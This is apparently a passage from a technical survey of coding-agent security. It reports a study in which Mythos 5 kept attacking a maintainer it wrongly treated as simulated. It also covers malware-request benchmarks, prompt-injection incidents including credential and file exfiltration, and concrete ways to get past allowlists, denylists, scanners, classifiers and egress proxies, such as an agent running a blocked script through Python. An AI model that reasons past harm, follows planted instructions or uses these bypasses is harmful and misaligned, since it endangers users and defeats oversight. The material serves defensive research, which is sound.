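Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it would have stopped if it had been given evidence that they were real. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to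 the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether the maintainer was part of the challenge.

With about four pieces of evidence of harm added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 pieces added. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The direct prohibition therefore worked far better than evidence of harm, but did not always prevent an attack. An operator would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the request, where the model might give it more weight than it gave the summary.

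Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These included Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which attacked in at most 1% of runs in the 100 scenarios. One likely reason they attacked more often in the replay is that it started with an attack already planned and about to begin. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was the only model in the comparison that never attacked.

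In the attacking runs, the models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for a coding agent, but many human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported continuing the attack, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training details.

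Anthropic reached a similar view after reviewing separate incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic identified two problems: biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes about its models.

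Many safety tests consist of a direct question or a single request. The replay suggests that passing one is weak evidence of what the model will do several hours into a difficult task.

### Asking an agent for malware

In *Breaking the Code*, the user asks for malicious software, so its rates aren't comparable with AISI's. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts, describes Saha and colleagues' test, JAWS-Bench, as the only one that combines agents with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). The simplest version of the test, though, makes the malicious request without a jailbreak.

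In each test, the agent gets an empty folder with a written request (182 requests), a malicious file with a gap to fill (100 files), or a larger malicious project with one function missing (180 projects). The researchers ran OpenHands with seven models, including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each percentage in the table is a share of all requests.

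| Starting point | Agent went along | Output was harmful | Harmful code had valid syntax | Harmful code ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One incomplete file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Larger project | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The first row appears to average all seven models and the others to leave out the small Llama 3 8B, so minor differences between the rows mean little. The larger differences show that the models agreed more often to finish malicious code than to start it. Saha and colleagues suggest that existing code makes the request look like an ordinary completion task.

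In about half of the runs in the second row, the agent's editing tool failed at least once to make the replacement, so the 4% is not evidence of caution. A model that edits files more reliably could produce working programs in many of the runs that failed.

In the last column, a program counted as running if it finished without reporting an error. The test didn't check whether the program had done any damage.

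Models produced harmful output much more often when requests described an attack in neutral terms instead of naming it. For example, a request might ask for a way to send enough traffic to a network to use up its bandwidth, rather than for a flood attack. With neutral wording, the share of requests that produced harmful output rose from 15% to 49% for GPT-4.1 and from 19% to 65% for o1.

The agent software also weakened refusals. When requests named the attack, models produced harmful output on average 1.6 times as often in OpenHands as on their own. One reason, seen in the logs, is that OpenHands automatically told a model to continue after it refused. The model then often began planning an "educational" version that grew into a complete program. GPT-4.1's rate of harmful output instead fell from 34% on its own to 15% in OpenHands, largely because it stopped to ask questions and there was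 no user to answer them.

Agents went along with fewer requests when told to inspect the request and the project for possible harm before starting, and to refuse if they found any. On the larger projects, this instruction lowered the share of requests accepted by 19 to 43 percentage points for four models, but made almost no difference for Qwen3. The tests contained only malicious projects, so they don't show how often the instruction would make agents refuse legitimate work.

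### RedCode, the first broad benchmark

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of whether agents will run risky code. The models it tested, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are long superseded, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents. Its method is still useful because it checks what actually happened to the computer.

The researchers took 12 risky scenarios from earlier safety tests and 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of programming flaws that MITRE maintains. They wrote a short Python program for each scenario and used GPT-4 and Mistral Large to generate variations. After discarding poor examples and running the rest to confirm that they worked as intended, they had 30 programs per scenario, or 750 in all. GPT-4 translated 600 of these, covering 20 scenarios, into Bash, a common shell language. It then wrote two plain-English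 versions of every Python and Bash program, a short summary and a set of step-by-step instructions. The programs and their plain-English versions made 4,050 tests in total.

Each test ran in a Docker container with the necessary files, websites and servers. If the task was to delete the system's password file, a script checked the container afterwards to see whether the file was gone. If the task was to read a file, the script searched the output for text from the file. It then recorded a refusal, a failed attempt or a success, so the results didn't rely on another model's judgment of whether the agent did harm.

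The researchers tested 19 combinations of a model and one of three agent frameworks: OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeAct and ReAct. Success rates were high overall, and three differences stood out:

- Agents refused most often when the code affected the operating system or its files. They seldom refused code with a less obvious problem, such as a predictable random number generator in a security program.
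- In the comparison using GPT-4, plain-English requests met fewer refusals and succeeded more often than the equivalent code. Step-by-step instructions succeeded more often than summaries.
- Agents refused Bash programs less often than Python programs that did the same thing.

OpenCodeInterpreter refused more often than the other two frameworks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to restrictions written into its software, so a refusal in these results doesn't always come from the model.

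Some of GPT-4's refusals probably depended on clues in the test. The researchers had put words like "dangerous" and "malicious" in some web addresses, and agents refused less often when the addresses contained random characters instead. A real attacker would be unlikely to use such words. Together with the effect of neutral wording in JAWS-Bench, this suggests that the older models relied heavily on warning words.

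A smaller part of RedCode tested whether models would write malware when given the name and description of a Python function to complete. In an agent, GPT-4 refused 11% of the 160 requests, while Claude Opus refused 97%. GPT-3.5 refused 88% on its own but only 31% in an agent. Some of that difference may come from extra attempts, because the agents could revise their code after seeing a judge's score. Antivirus products flagged at most 5.6% of any model's programs as malicious, which suggests that much of the code was crude.

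### From a measured rate to a real risk

Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request. RedCode counts stopping a computer's remote login service as risky, but administrators do this for ordinary reasons. Deleting a password file in a disposable container harms nobody. Some of RedCode's "successful attacks" are therefore commands that a sensible agent might run after checking its environment. Context matters even more in security work, where testers are asked to break into certain machines but may commit a crime if they break into others. If a test contains only harmful requests, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so developers also need to measure how often an agent refuses legitimate work.

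Repeated attempts make a low rate less reassuring. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts:

1. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98.
2. All 100 fail with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.13.
3. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.13, or about 87%.

The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which may well be false in practice. The 2% could be an average over 100 different requests, of which two always work and 98 never do. Repeating one of the 98 would then achieve nothing. An operator might also block the account after the first few attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the wording could do better than 87%. Published averages often aren't enough to tell which case applies. For example, Saha and colleagues ran each request once, so their results don't show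 whether a request that failed would have worked on the next try.

An agent also can't refuse to run harmful code if it has no way to see the harm, as with the routine-looking setup command in the 0DIN attack or a script that another agent passes on without its source. A model that refused every request in RedCode and JAWS-Bench could still run that command or script. This matters for protecting agents because most of the defences proposed for coding agents rely on the model's judgement, as Jha and colleagues found.

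## Can code and commands be checked before they run?

A program can check an agent's commands reliably only if the agent needs a small, fixed set of them. If the agent may run any shell command or Python script, checks still stop many mistakes and some attacks, but an attacker who knows the check can often get the same action past it by writing it differently.

### Command allowlists

A command allowlist compares the text of a shell line with permitted patterns and runs the line without asking if it matches. Suppose an agent may run any line that begins with `echo`, which prints text, or `find`, which searches for files. Each of these lines matches, and each also runs `date`, which isn't on the list:

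```bash
echo hello; date                    # a second command
echo "$(date)"                      # a substitution
find . -maxdepth 0 -exec date \;    # a program that starts another
```

In the second line, the shell runs whatever is inside `$( )` before it starts `echo`. In the third, `find` itself starts `date`. `date` only prints the time, but any other program could take its place.

A stricter check could split chained commands and look inside substitutions, but it would have to read every line exactly as the shell does. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, had persistent trouble with this. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories from January to April 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the component that decides which commands may run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace this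 cluster to one assumption, that a checker can tell what a command is from its text. Several ordinary features break it:

- A backslash at the end of a line joins it to the next, so a checker may judge a different command from the one the shell runs.
- BusyBox packs many commands into one program and takes the command's name as an argument. Approving BusyBox approves them all.
- Many GNU tools accept shortened option names, so a search for a forbidden option's full name can miss it.

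*AgentXploit* (2026) describes a cruder case, a tool that checked only the first word and then gave the whole line to a shell.

The safer design compares the entire command and then runs the version it compared, so that no shell interprets the text again:

```python
import shlex, subprocess

ALLOWED = {("/usr/bin/wc", "-l", "orders.csv"), ("/usr/bin/date",)}
args = tuple(shlex.split(line))
if args in ALLOWED:
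    subprocess.run(args)
```

This works because counting lines and printing the date don't run anybody else's code. Adding `npm test` to the list would undo the protection, since the project's author decides what that command does.

Many developers allow far more than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters such as Python, which permits nearly anything. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules.

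In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted misleading material in coding tasks and ran six coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2, with individual security settings, including an allowlist, on and off. The allowlist reduced the share of the attacker's intended effects that occurred from 98.1% to 50.0%, and the agents completed almost as much of their legitimate work as they did without it. With the allowlist on, the share ranged from 18.3% in Qwen Code to 95.0% in gptme.

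One of Qwen Code's failures shows the problem with allowing interpreters. Planted text instructed the agent to run an unauthorised checking script, which the allowlist rejected. The agent finished its legitimate tests and then ran the same script through Python, which the list permitted. In another run, it completed the task without the script.

### Lists of forbidden commands

A denylist blocks the commands on it and passes the rest to the next check. In the same benchmark, denylists cut the attacker's effects from 41.7% to 1.3% across the four agents where Zhu and colleagues could switch them on and off. The allowlist tests used different tasks, so the figures don't show that denylists work better than allowlists. The planted text was also the same with the denylist on or off, but an attacker who knew the list could have asked for a command that wasn't on it.

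Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested how easy it is to get around a denylist by using a different command with the same effect as a blocked one. They collected 1,709 denylists from projects on GitHub. For seven file operations, such as reading and deleting, they had a model propose alternatives to the blocked commands, then ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it had the same effect. Among lists that blocked at least one command for an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% allowed another command that did the same thing, depending on the operation.

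One project had blocked six commands that display files, to protect the settings files where it kept secrets. Its list didn't include the commands for copying and comparing files, which can also display them. Closing such gaps would require blocking an average of 217 more commands for each operation. A list like this can stop an agent that carelessly uses the usual command, but not someone who is trying to read the secrets.

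Professional developers also leave gaps in their checks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions. Users can write rules that exempt commands from this review, but a built-in list stops those rules from exempting interpreters and shells. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted AWK, a text-processing tool that can start a shell, and reported this to Anthropic. The omission affects only users who have allowed AWK in their rules.

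### Scanning the program

A static scanner parses a program and refuses certain imports and calls. Researchers repeatedly bypassed PALChain's scanner, which had an incomplete list of forbidden names. But even a complete list wouldn't be enough, because Python lets a program choose names while it runs:

```python
import math

name = "sq" + "rt"
getattr(math, name)(9)    # 3.0
```

A scanner that blocks calls to `math.sqrt` will miss one if the program joins two strings to form the name `sqrt` as it runs, then looks it up with `getattr`. The program could also read the name from a file that changes after the scan. A strict scanner could reject every use of `getattr`, but many legitimate programs use it. The scanner would also have to inspect every module the program imports, including any the agent wrote earlier.

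Scanning is better at catching mistakes because they aren't deliberately disguised. If a model gets a path wrong while clearing a temporary folder, it will probably still write an ordinary deletion call, and a scanner can stop the program there and ask the user. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends a similar check on build and deployment files, flagging any AI-written change that adds network access, downloads something or runs a shell command.

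Developers can also use static analysis to reduce approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code used it to run simple commands such as `echo` without asking for approval. This is safe only if the analysis rejects lines like the three at the start of this section.

### Why a model breaks taint tracking

Taint tracking labels untrusted data and follows the labels through a program. At run time, it can stop a command that labelled data has reached. The developer has to specify where untrusted data enters, which operations it must not reach (the sinks), and which operations make it safe, such as parsing it as a date. The tracker has to preserve the labels whenever the program joins, cuts or converts text.

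In a web application, most untrusted data arrives in requests from visitors, but an agent receives it from many more sources. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories, skill descriptions, and files in the user's workspace, among others.

The larger difficulty is tracking data through the model itself. Suppose a web page says that a project keeps its tests in a folder called `checks`, and the agent then runs the tests in `checks`. In an ordinary program, an instruction would have copied that word from the page into the command, and the tracker could have copied the label with it. A model generates the word from everything in its context, so the tracker has no copying step to follow.

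A tracker that labels everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted will block ordinary work, as it does in teams of agents, but one that leaves the output unlabelled will miss the influence of every planted instruction. The tracker could search the command for text that also appears on the untrusted page, which would catch a copied web address but not one the model had encoded. The page might also influence which command the model chooses without any of its text appearing in that command. CaMeL keeps the labels usable by having an interpreter, rather than the model, pass data between tools.

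Developers can also trace data through source code before a program runs, but this was slow on the agent OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues ran the 104 standard security queries of CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, on OpenClaw's 16,433 source files. They gave each query four hours, and 21 didn't finish, including the one for command injection.

### How carefully people approve commands

With an approval prompt, the user can catch problems that no pattern covers, such as a deletion in the wrong project, but only if they read the command and its text shows what it will do.

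Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve most commands, since most are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they object more often when asked about a whole course of action.

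An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. The 1,053 professional testers hired for this coding study each had one prompt per session replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were in a study, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. That might explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell during a session.

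One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic found that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced prompts by 84%, because commands confined to the project folder and cut off from the network no longer needed approval. People would probably read fewer prompts more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks this prevented.

### Approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a guard model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two steps. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, checks the action first. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision.

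The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A misled agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow a dangerous command, and text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also can't determine where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier has no way to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

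Anthropic published error rates for both steps:

| Actions tested | Error | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff use | Blocked a safe action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Allowed a risky action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a risky action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms, which makes the product usable, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

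Later versions did better in some tests. In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But at a 7% miss rate, three independent attempts would have about a 20% chance of getting past the classifier at least once.

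Trajectory Labs, a testing company, measured resistance to prompt injection for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without checks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Automated approval had a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

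Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing software systems. A classifier's error rate covers only the actions it checks, and many of the risky actions in this test were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The 81% figure is a poor estimate for everyday use because ambiguous requests are the hardest cases for a check that depends on what the user wanted.

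A cautious reviewer can also prevent a lot of useful work. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, having a small model review permission requests cut the share of the attacker's effects that occurred from 95.6% to 29.2%, but completed work also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%. Qwen Code stopped every attack but completed only half its work. Codex completed nearly all of its work, but 81.7% of the attacker's effects still occurred. TOOLROSETTA found that a guard's verdict can depend on whether the agent writes an action as JSON or as a shell command.

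A user can also introduce an attack unknowingly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a colleague tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a check based on the user's wishes finds nothing unusual when the user supplied the instruction. Auto mode is now meant to refuse to send secrets outside even when the user requests it, but a classifier still has to recognise the attempt.

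### Flaws in the code that does the checking

All these checks are software, usually inside the agent's own program. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues audited this software in OpenClaw. They collected 446 published flaws, along with the source code from before each repair. The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone get around an authorisation check. Another 30 allowed command injection, and 16 were denylists that lacked an entry. Their records overlap with those of Suwansathit and colleagues, so adding the two studies' counts would count some flaws twice.

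Ten of the flaws left a gap between checking something and using it. For example, a program might approve a file path, but an attacker could make that path lead to a different file before the program opens it. An add-on's setup code can also run before the agent checks whether the add-on is allowed. OpenClaw's components all run with the user's full permissions, so no internal barrier contains the damage when one fails.

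Ordinary scanners missed most of the flaws they were tested on. Zhang and colleagues held back 217 of the flaws for testing, and counted one as caught if a scanner gave a warning anywhere in a file involved in its repair. By this generous measure, Semgrep, another common scanner, caught 21.7% and CodeQL caught 13.8%. Adding rules written specifically for agents raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%.

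The new rules also raised many false alarms. On OpenClaw's code as of 5 June, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample were correct. The scanners did worst on incomplete denylists, finding at most half, because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one. A developer could use such a scanner to choose which code to review, but not to certify that an agent's permission checks work.

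### Which checks can serve as a security boundary

A security boundary has to hold against an attacker who knows how it works and can keep trying. An allowlist can do this if it covers the whole command, the program runs exactly what it checked, and nothing on the list can start other code. Semantic Kernel's repaired search filter applies the same principle by allowing only a small part of Python. Taint labels can also support a boundary when an interpreter carries the data, as in CaMeL, but not when a model does.

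Denylists, scanners, approval prompts, classifiers, and allowlists that match only the start of a line do not meet this standard. They are still worth using against accidents, because an agent that misunderstands a request isn't trying to get around them. Automated approval looks better than the inattentive clicking it often replaces, though Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

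A coding agent can't rely on the stronger kind of allowlist for most of its work, because it has to build and test programs that nobody could have listed in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* therefore recommends running the agent in an isolated environment even when the classifier is on.

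## Which kinds of isolation limit the damage, and what does each contain?

Isolation limits what code can reach while it runs, so it still helps even when a model has followed a planted instruction and no check has blocked the command. Virtual machines give the strongest general separation between hostile code and the host. But the damage depends at least as much on which files, credentials and network destinations the operator makes available inside the sandbox.

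### What has to be contained

A sandbox may need to limit access to six things:

- Files. Hostile code can read private data or alter programs that somebody runs later.
- The network. The code can send data out, download more code or attack other machines, including internal ones that outsiders can't reach.
- Credentials. A stolen key may work from anywhere, even after the operator has deleted the sandbox.
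- Other users' sessions. On a shared service, one customer's code might read another customer's files.
- Computing resources. A script can fill the disk, use up the memory or mine cryptocurrency at the operator's expense.
- Anything that outlasts the task. A command added to a start-up file runs later, perhaps outside the sandbox.

### How each boundary works

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or connect to a network. It requests these operations through system calls. Most isolation works by restricting these calls or by having something other than the host's kernel handle them.

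A restricted interpreter works inside the application. PALChain's checks and Jinja's sandboxed environment are examples. Code that gets past them can immediately use the application's memory, files and keys. An interpreter that supports only a few operations, like the one in CaMeL, is easier to defend than ordinary Python with the dangerous parts removed.

The operating system can also apply rules to a single process and everything it starts. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can forbid opening network connections, but it can't read file names and so can't protect one particular folder. Landlock limits a process to listed files and folders. bubblewrap runs a program in an environment that contains only chosen folders and can exclude the network. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a written profile of permitted actions.

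Developers combine Linux sandboxing tools because each restricts different things. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. By June 2026, Codex used bubblewrap and seccomp. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to help block privilege escalation.

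A container uses similar kernel features, can limit memory and processor time, and has its own system files. Linux software therefore usually runs in it unchanged. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container.

An attacker may not need a kernel flaw to do damage from inside a container. The code interpreter in Unit 42's investment assistant ran in a container on a rented cloud machine. A malicious user got the interpreter to query the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can look up information about itself. The service returned an access token for the machine's cloud account, which the attacker could use. The container worked as configured, but nobody had blocked that address. Unit 42 recommends blocking internal addresses, sharing as few folders as possible with the container, removing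 special privileges and capping memory and processor use.

gVisor puts another layer between the code and the host. It is an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work, so it answers the code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then get past the limits on gVisor's own process.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Traditional virtual machines also imitate many hardware devices, which adds overhead and gives attackers more code to probe. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker to avoid this. According to AWS, a Firecracker machine has a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting it. Firecracker also includes a "jailer", which applies seccomp and other kernel limits to the program that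 runs each machine, in case code breaks out of the machine into that program.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for running programs inside a browser or another application. The program has its own block of memory and can affect the outside only through functions that the application gives it. Pyodide, which is Python compiled to WebAssembly, normally lets Python code call the JavaScript around it, so a script in a web page may reach whatever that page can reach. A developer using Pyodide as a security boundary has to remove or isolate that connection, for example by running Pyodide on a separate web address that holds no user data.

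### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What an attacker must break | Start-up and overhead | Compatibility | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The interpreter's own checks | No separate system to start | Only the permitted operations | Formulas, filters and fixed plans |
| Rules on one process | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules | Low; programs run directly on the host | Most command-line tools, with exceptions | Coding agents on a developer's machine |
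| Container | The host's kernel, or a careless setting | No kernel to start | Most Linux software | Builds and tests; hostile code needs a further layer |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the limits around it | Slower system calls | Much Linux software, but not every kernel feature | Hosted interpreters with many users |
| Firecracker | The virtual machine software, then the jailer's limits | About 100–150 ms; about 3 MB per machine | Unmodified Linux programs, but no graphics processors | Hostile code from many customers |
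| WebAssembly (Pyodide) | The runtime, or a function the application provides | Loads a Python interpreter; slower than ordinary Python | Python packages that support it | Small calculations, often in a browser |

The Firecracker figures come from *Firecracker* (Colyer, 2020), a summary of AWS's research paper. Starting a virtual machine took about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to create it. The 3 MB is the memory used by the virtual machine software, not counting what the guest system uses. QEMU, an older and more general program for running virtual machines, needed 131 MB. AWS gives a similar start-up time of under 125 milliseconds on one of its servers. Firecracker's weak point in 2020 was reading from and writing to disk, which matters for an agent that builds large projects.

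AWS (2020) needed to run strangers' programs on shared machines, as a hosted code interpreter does. It rejected both containers and programming language runtimes as ways to separate those programs, because of problems with isolation and compatibility. AWS gave these reasons while explaining its own product.

Anthropic uses three of these approaches. Code in its chat product, claude.ai, runs in a gVisor container. Claude Code uses operating-system rules, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic reasons that a developer can judge a request to run a command outside the sandbox, but most office workers can't, so Cowork needs a boundary without exceptions. However, a company's security software can't inspect the inside of the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards but can't monitor it live.

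### Why file limits and egress control need each other

Egress control restricts which network destinations running code may contact. In the sales spreadsheet attack, suppose the agent runs on an analyst's own laptop. The script needs to read the orders, but it also includes steps that come from the customer's planted note.

| Step in the script | File limits only | Egress control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
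| Read the cloud keys | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Send the orders to the customer's server | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Add a command to the shell's start-up file | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Outcome | The customer gets the orders | The customer gets the keys later | The customer gets neither this way |

With egress control alone, the script can't send the keys itself. But the command it adds to the start-up file can send them, because it runs outside the sandbox, with ordinary network access, when the analyst next opens a terminal.

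The same reasoning applies to files inside the project. When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing the agent's settings, shell start-up files, editor settings and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain moments). This would stop a shell command from making the settings change used in the Copilot attack. Codex similarly makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. Neither product can protect the project's own code this way, because the agent's job is to change that code.

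### How egress control works

In a strict design, running code can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that decides whether to pass each connection on. In Claude Code's sandbox, the proxy checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Tools such as npm use the proxy automatically, but most database drivers don't, so they can't connect even to an allowed host.

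DNS lookups can't leave this sandbox directly either, so it should stop 0DIN's demonstration when the setup script tries to fetch its program from a DNS record. If the script got the program some other way, the reverse shell could still connect only to an approved destination.

A check on host names has several weaknesses:

- An attacker may be able to use an allowed site to receive data. For example, anyone can open an account on GitHub, so allowing `github.com` may let a script upload files to the attacker's account.
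- The proxy normally can't read encrypted traffic. A script can name an allowed host when it opens a connection and then ask for a different site inside the encrypted part, if both sites use the same delivery network. This is called domain fronting.
- A host name can point to a public address when the proxy checks it and an internal one when the connection opens. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's check reduces this risk, known as DNS rebinding, without eliminating it.

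Anthropic learned about the first weakness from an outside researcher. Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com`. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved destination.

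The repaired proxy inspects requests to that address and rejects any without the session's own token. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as permission to use every function on it. It also reports that established components such as gVisor and seccomp have held up across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. A developer building a sandbox should probably spend most of the review time on custom components.

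### How a proxy can hold credentials

Code often needs to use a credential, but it doesn't need to see it. A proxy can add the real value after the request has left the sandbox. OpenAI's *Shell* describes this arrangement for OpenAI's hosted containers, and Claude Code offers a similar one. For a script that calls a weather service, it works as follows:

1. The operator gives the proxy the real key and lists the weather service as the only host that may receive it.
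2. The sandbox contains a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and the script puts this in its request.
3. The request goes to the proxy, which checks the destination.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
5. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the script.

If a planted instruction makes the script send the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets a useless word. As in Cloudflare's code mode, the script can still do anything the key permits, so the operator should choose a key with few permissions.

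A reply could also reveal the real key to the script, unless the proxy removes the key first. OpenAI's example calls a test website that repeats the headers it receives, including the key.

The proxy must decrypt the traffic to change the request, then encrypt it again. In Claude Code, this decryption is an experimental setting. If it is off, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the request, but the key stays secret. Two other defaults give less protection. If the operator doesn't specify which hosts may receive a key, the proxy supplies it to every allowed domain. If the operator gives a pattern for finding a secret in a file and nothing matches, the script can usually read the real file.

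Some services, such as AWS, need more than a simple replacement. An AWS request carries a signature calculated from its contents and a secret key, so the proxy has to calculate a new signature with the real key. Claude Code's proxy can do this for ordinary AWS requests but not for some kinds of upload.

A proxy can also narrow what a credential allows. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. Its GitHub proxy allows API requests only for repositories attached to the session and blocks branch deletion. It doesn't restrict which branches the agent can change, so the project's owner has to set those limits on GitHub.

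OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that a secure store doesn't protect secrets once the operator copies them into the sandbox, where generated code can read them. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available during project setup and removes them before the agent starts, which protects them from the agent's commands. But OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that setup scripts have full internet access, so a malicious package installed during setup could still steal any secrets it can read.

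### What current products isolate by default

In a note about Anthropic's containment post, Willison (2026) complains that vendors seldom document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox. Existing documentation shows that default restrictions differ widely between products, even those from the same company.

| Product, with date of documentation | Where code runs | Default network access |
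|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine (October 2026) | Directly on the machine; the sandbox is off | Whatever the user's account can reach |
| Claude Code in the cloud (November 2026) | A new virtual machine for each session | Package registries and other listed domains |
| Codex on the user's machine (June 2026) | An operating-system sandbox | None |
| Codex in the cloud (June 2026) | An isolated container | None after setup |
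| OpenAI's Agents API (October 2026) | A hosted Linux sandbox | Unrestricted |

#### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can then write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can still read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks this. On Windows, the sandbox runs only in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows. A sandboxed command there can start Windows programs unless the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

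The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. A planted instruction could get Claude to read a key with one tool and send it away with another, if the permission rules allowed both. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or the same kind of operating-system sandbox.

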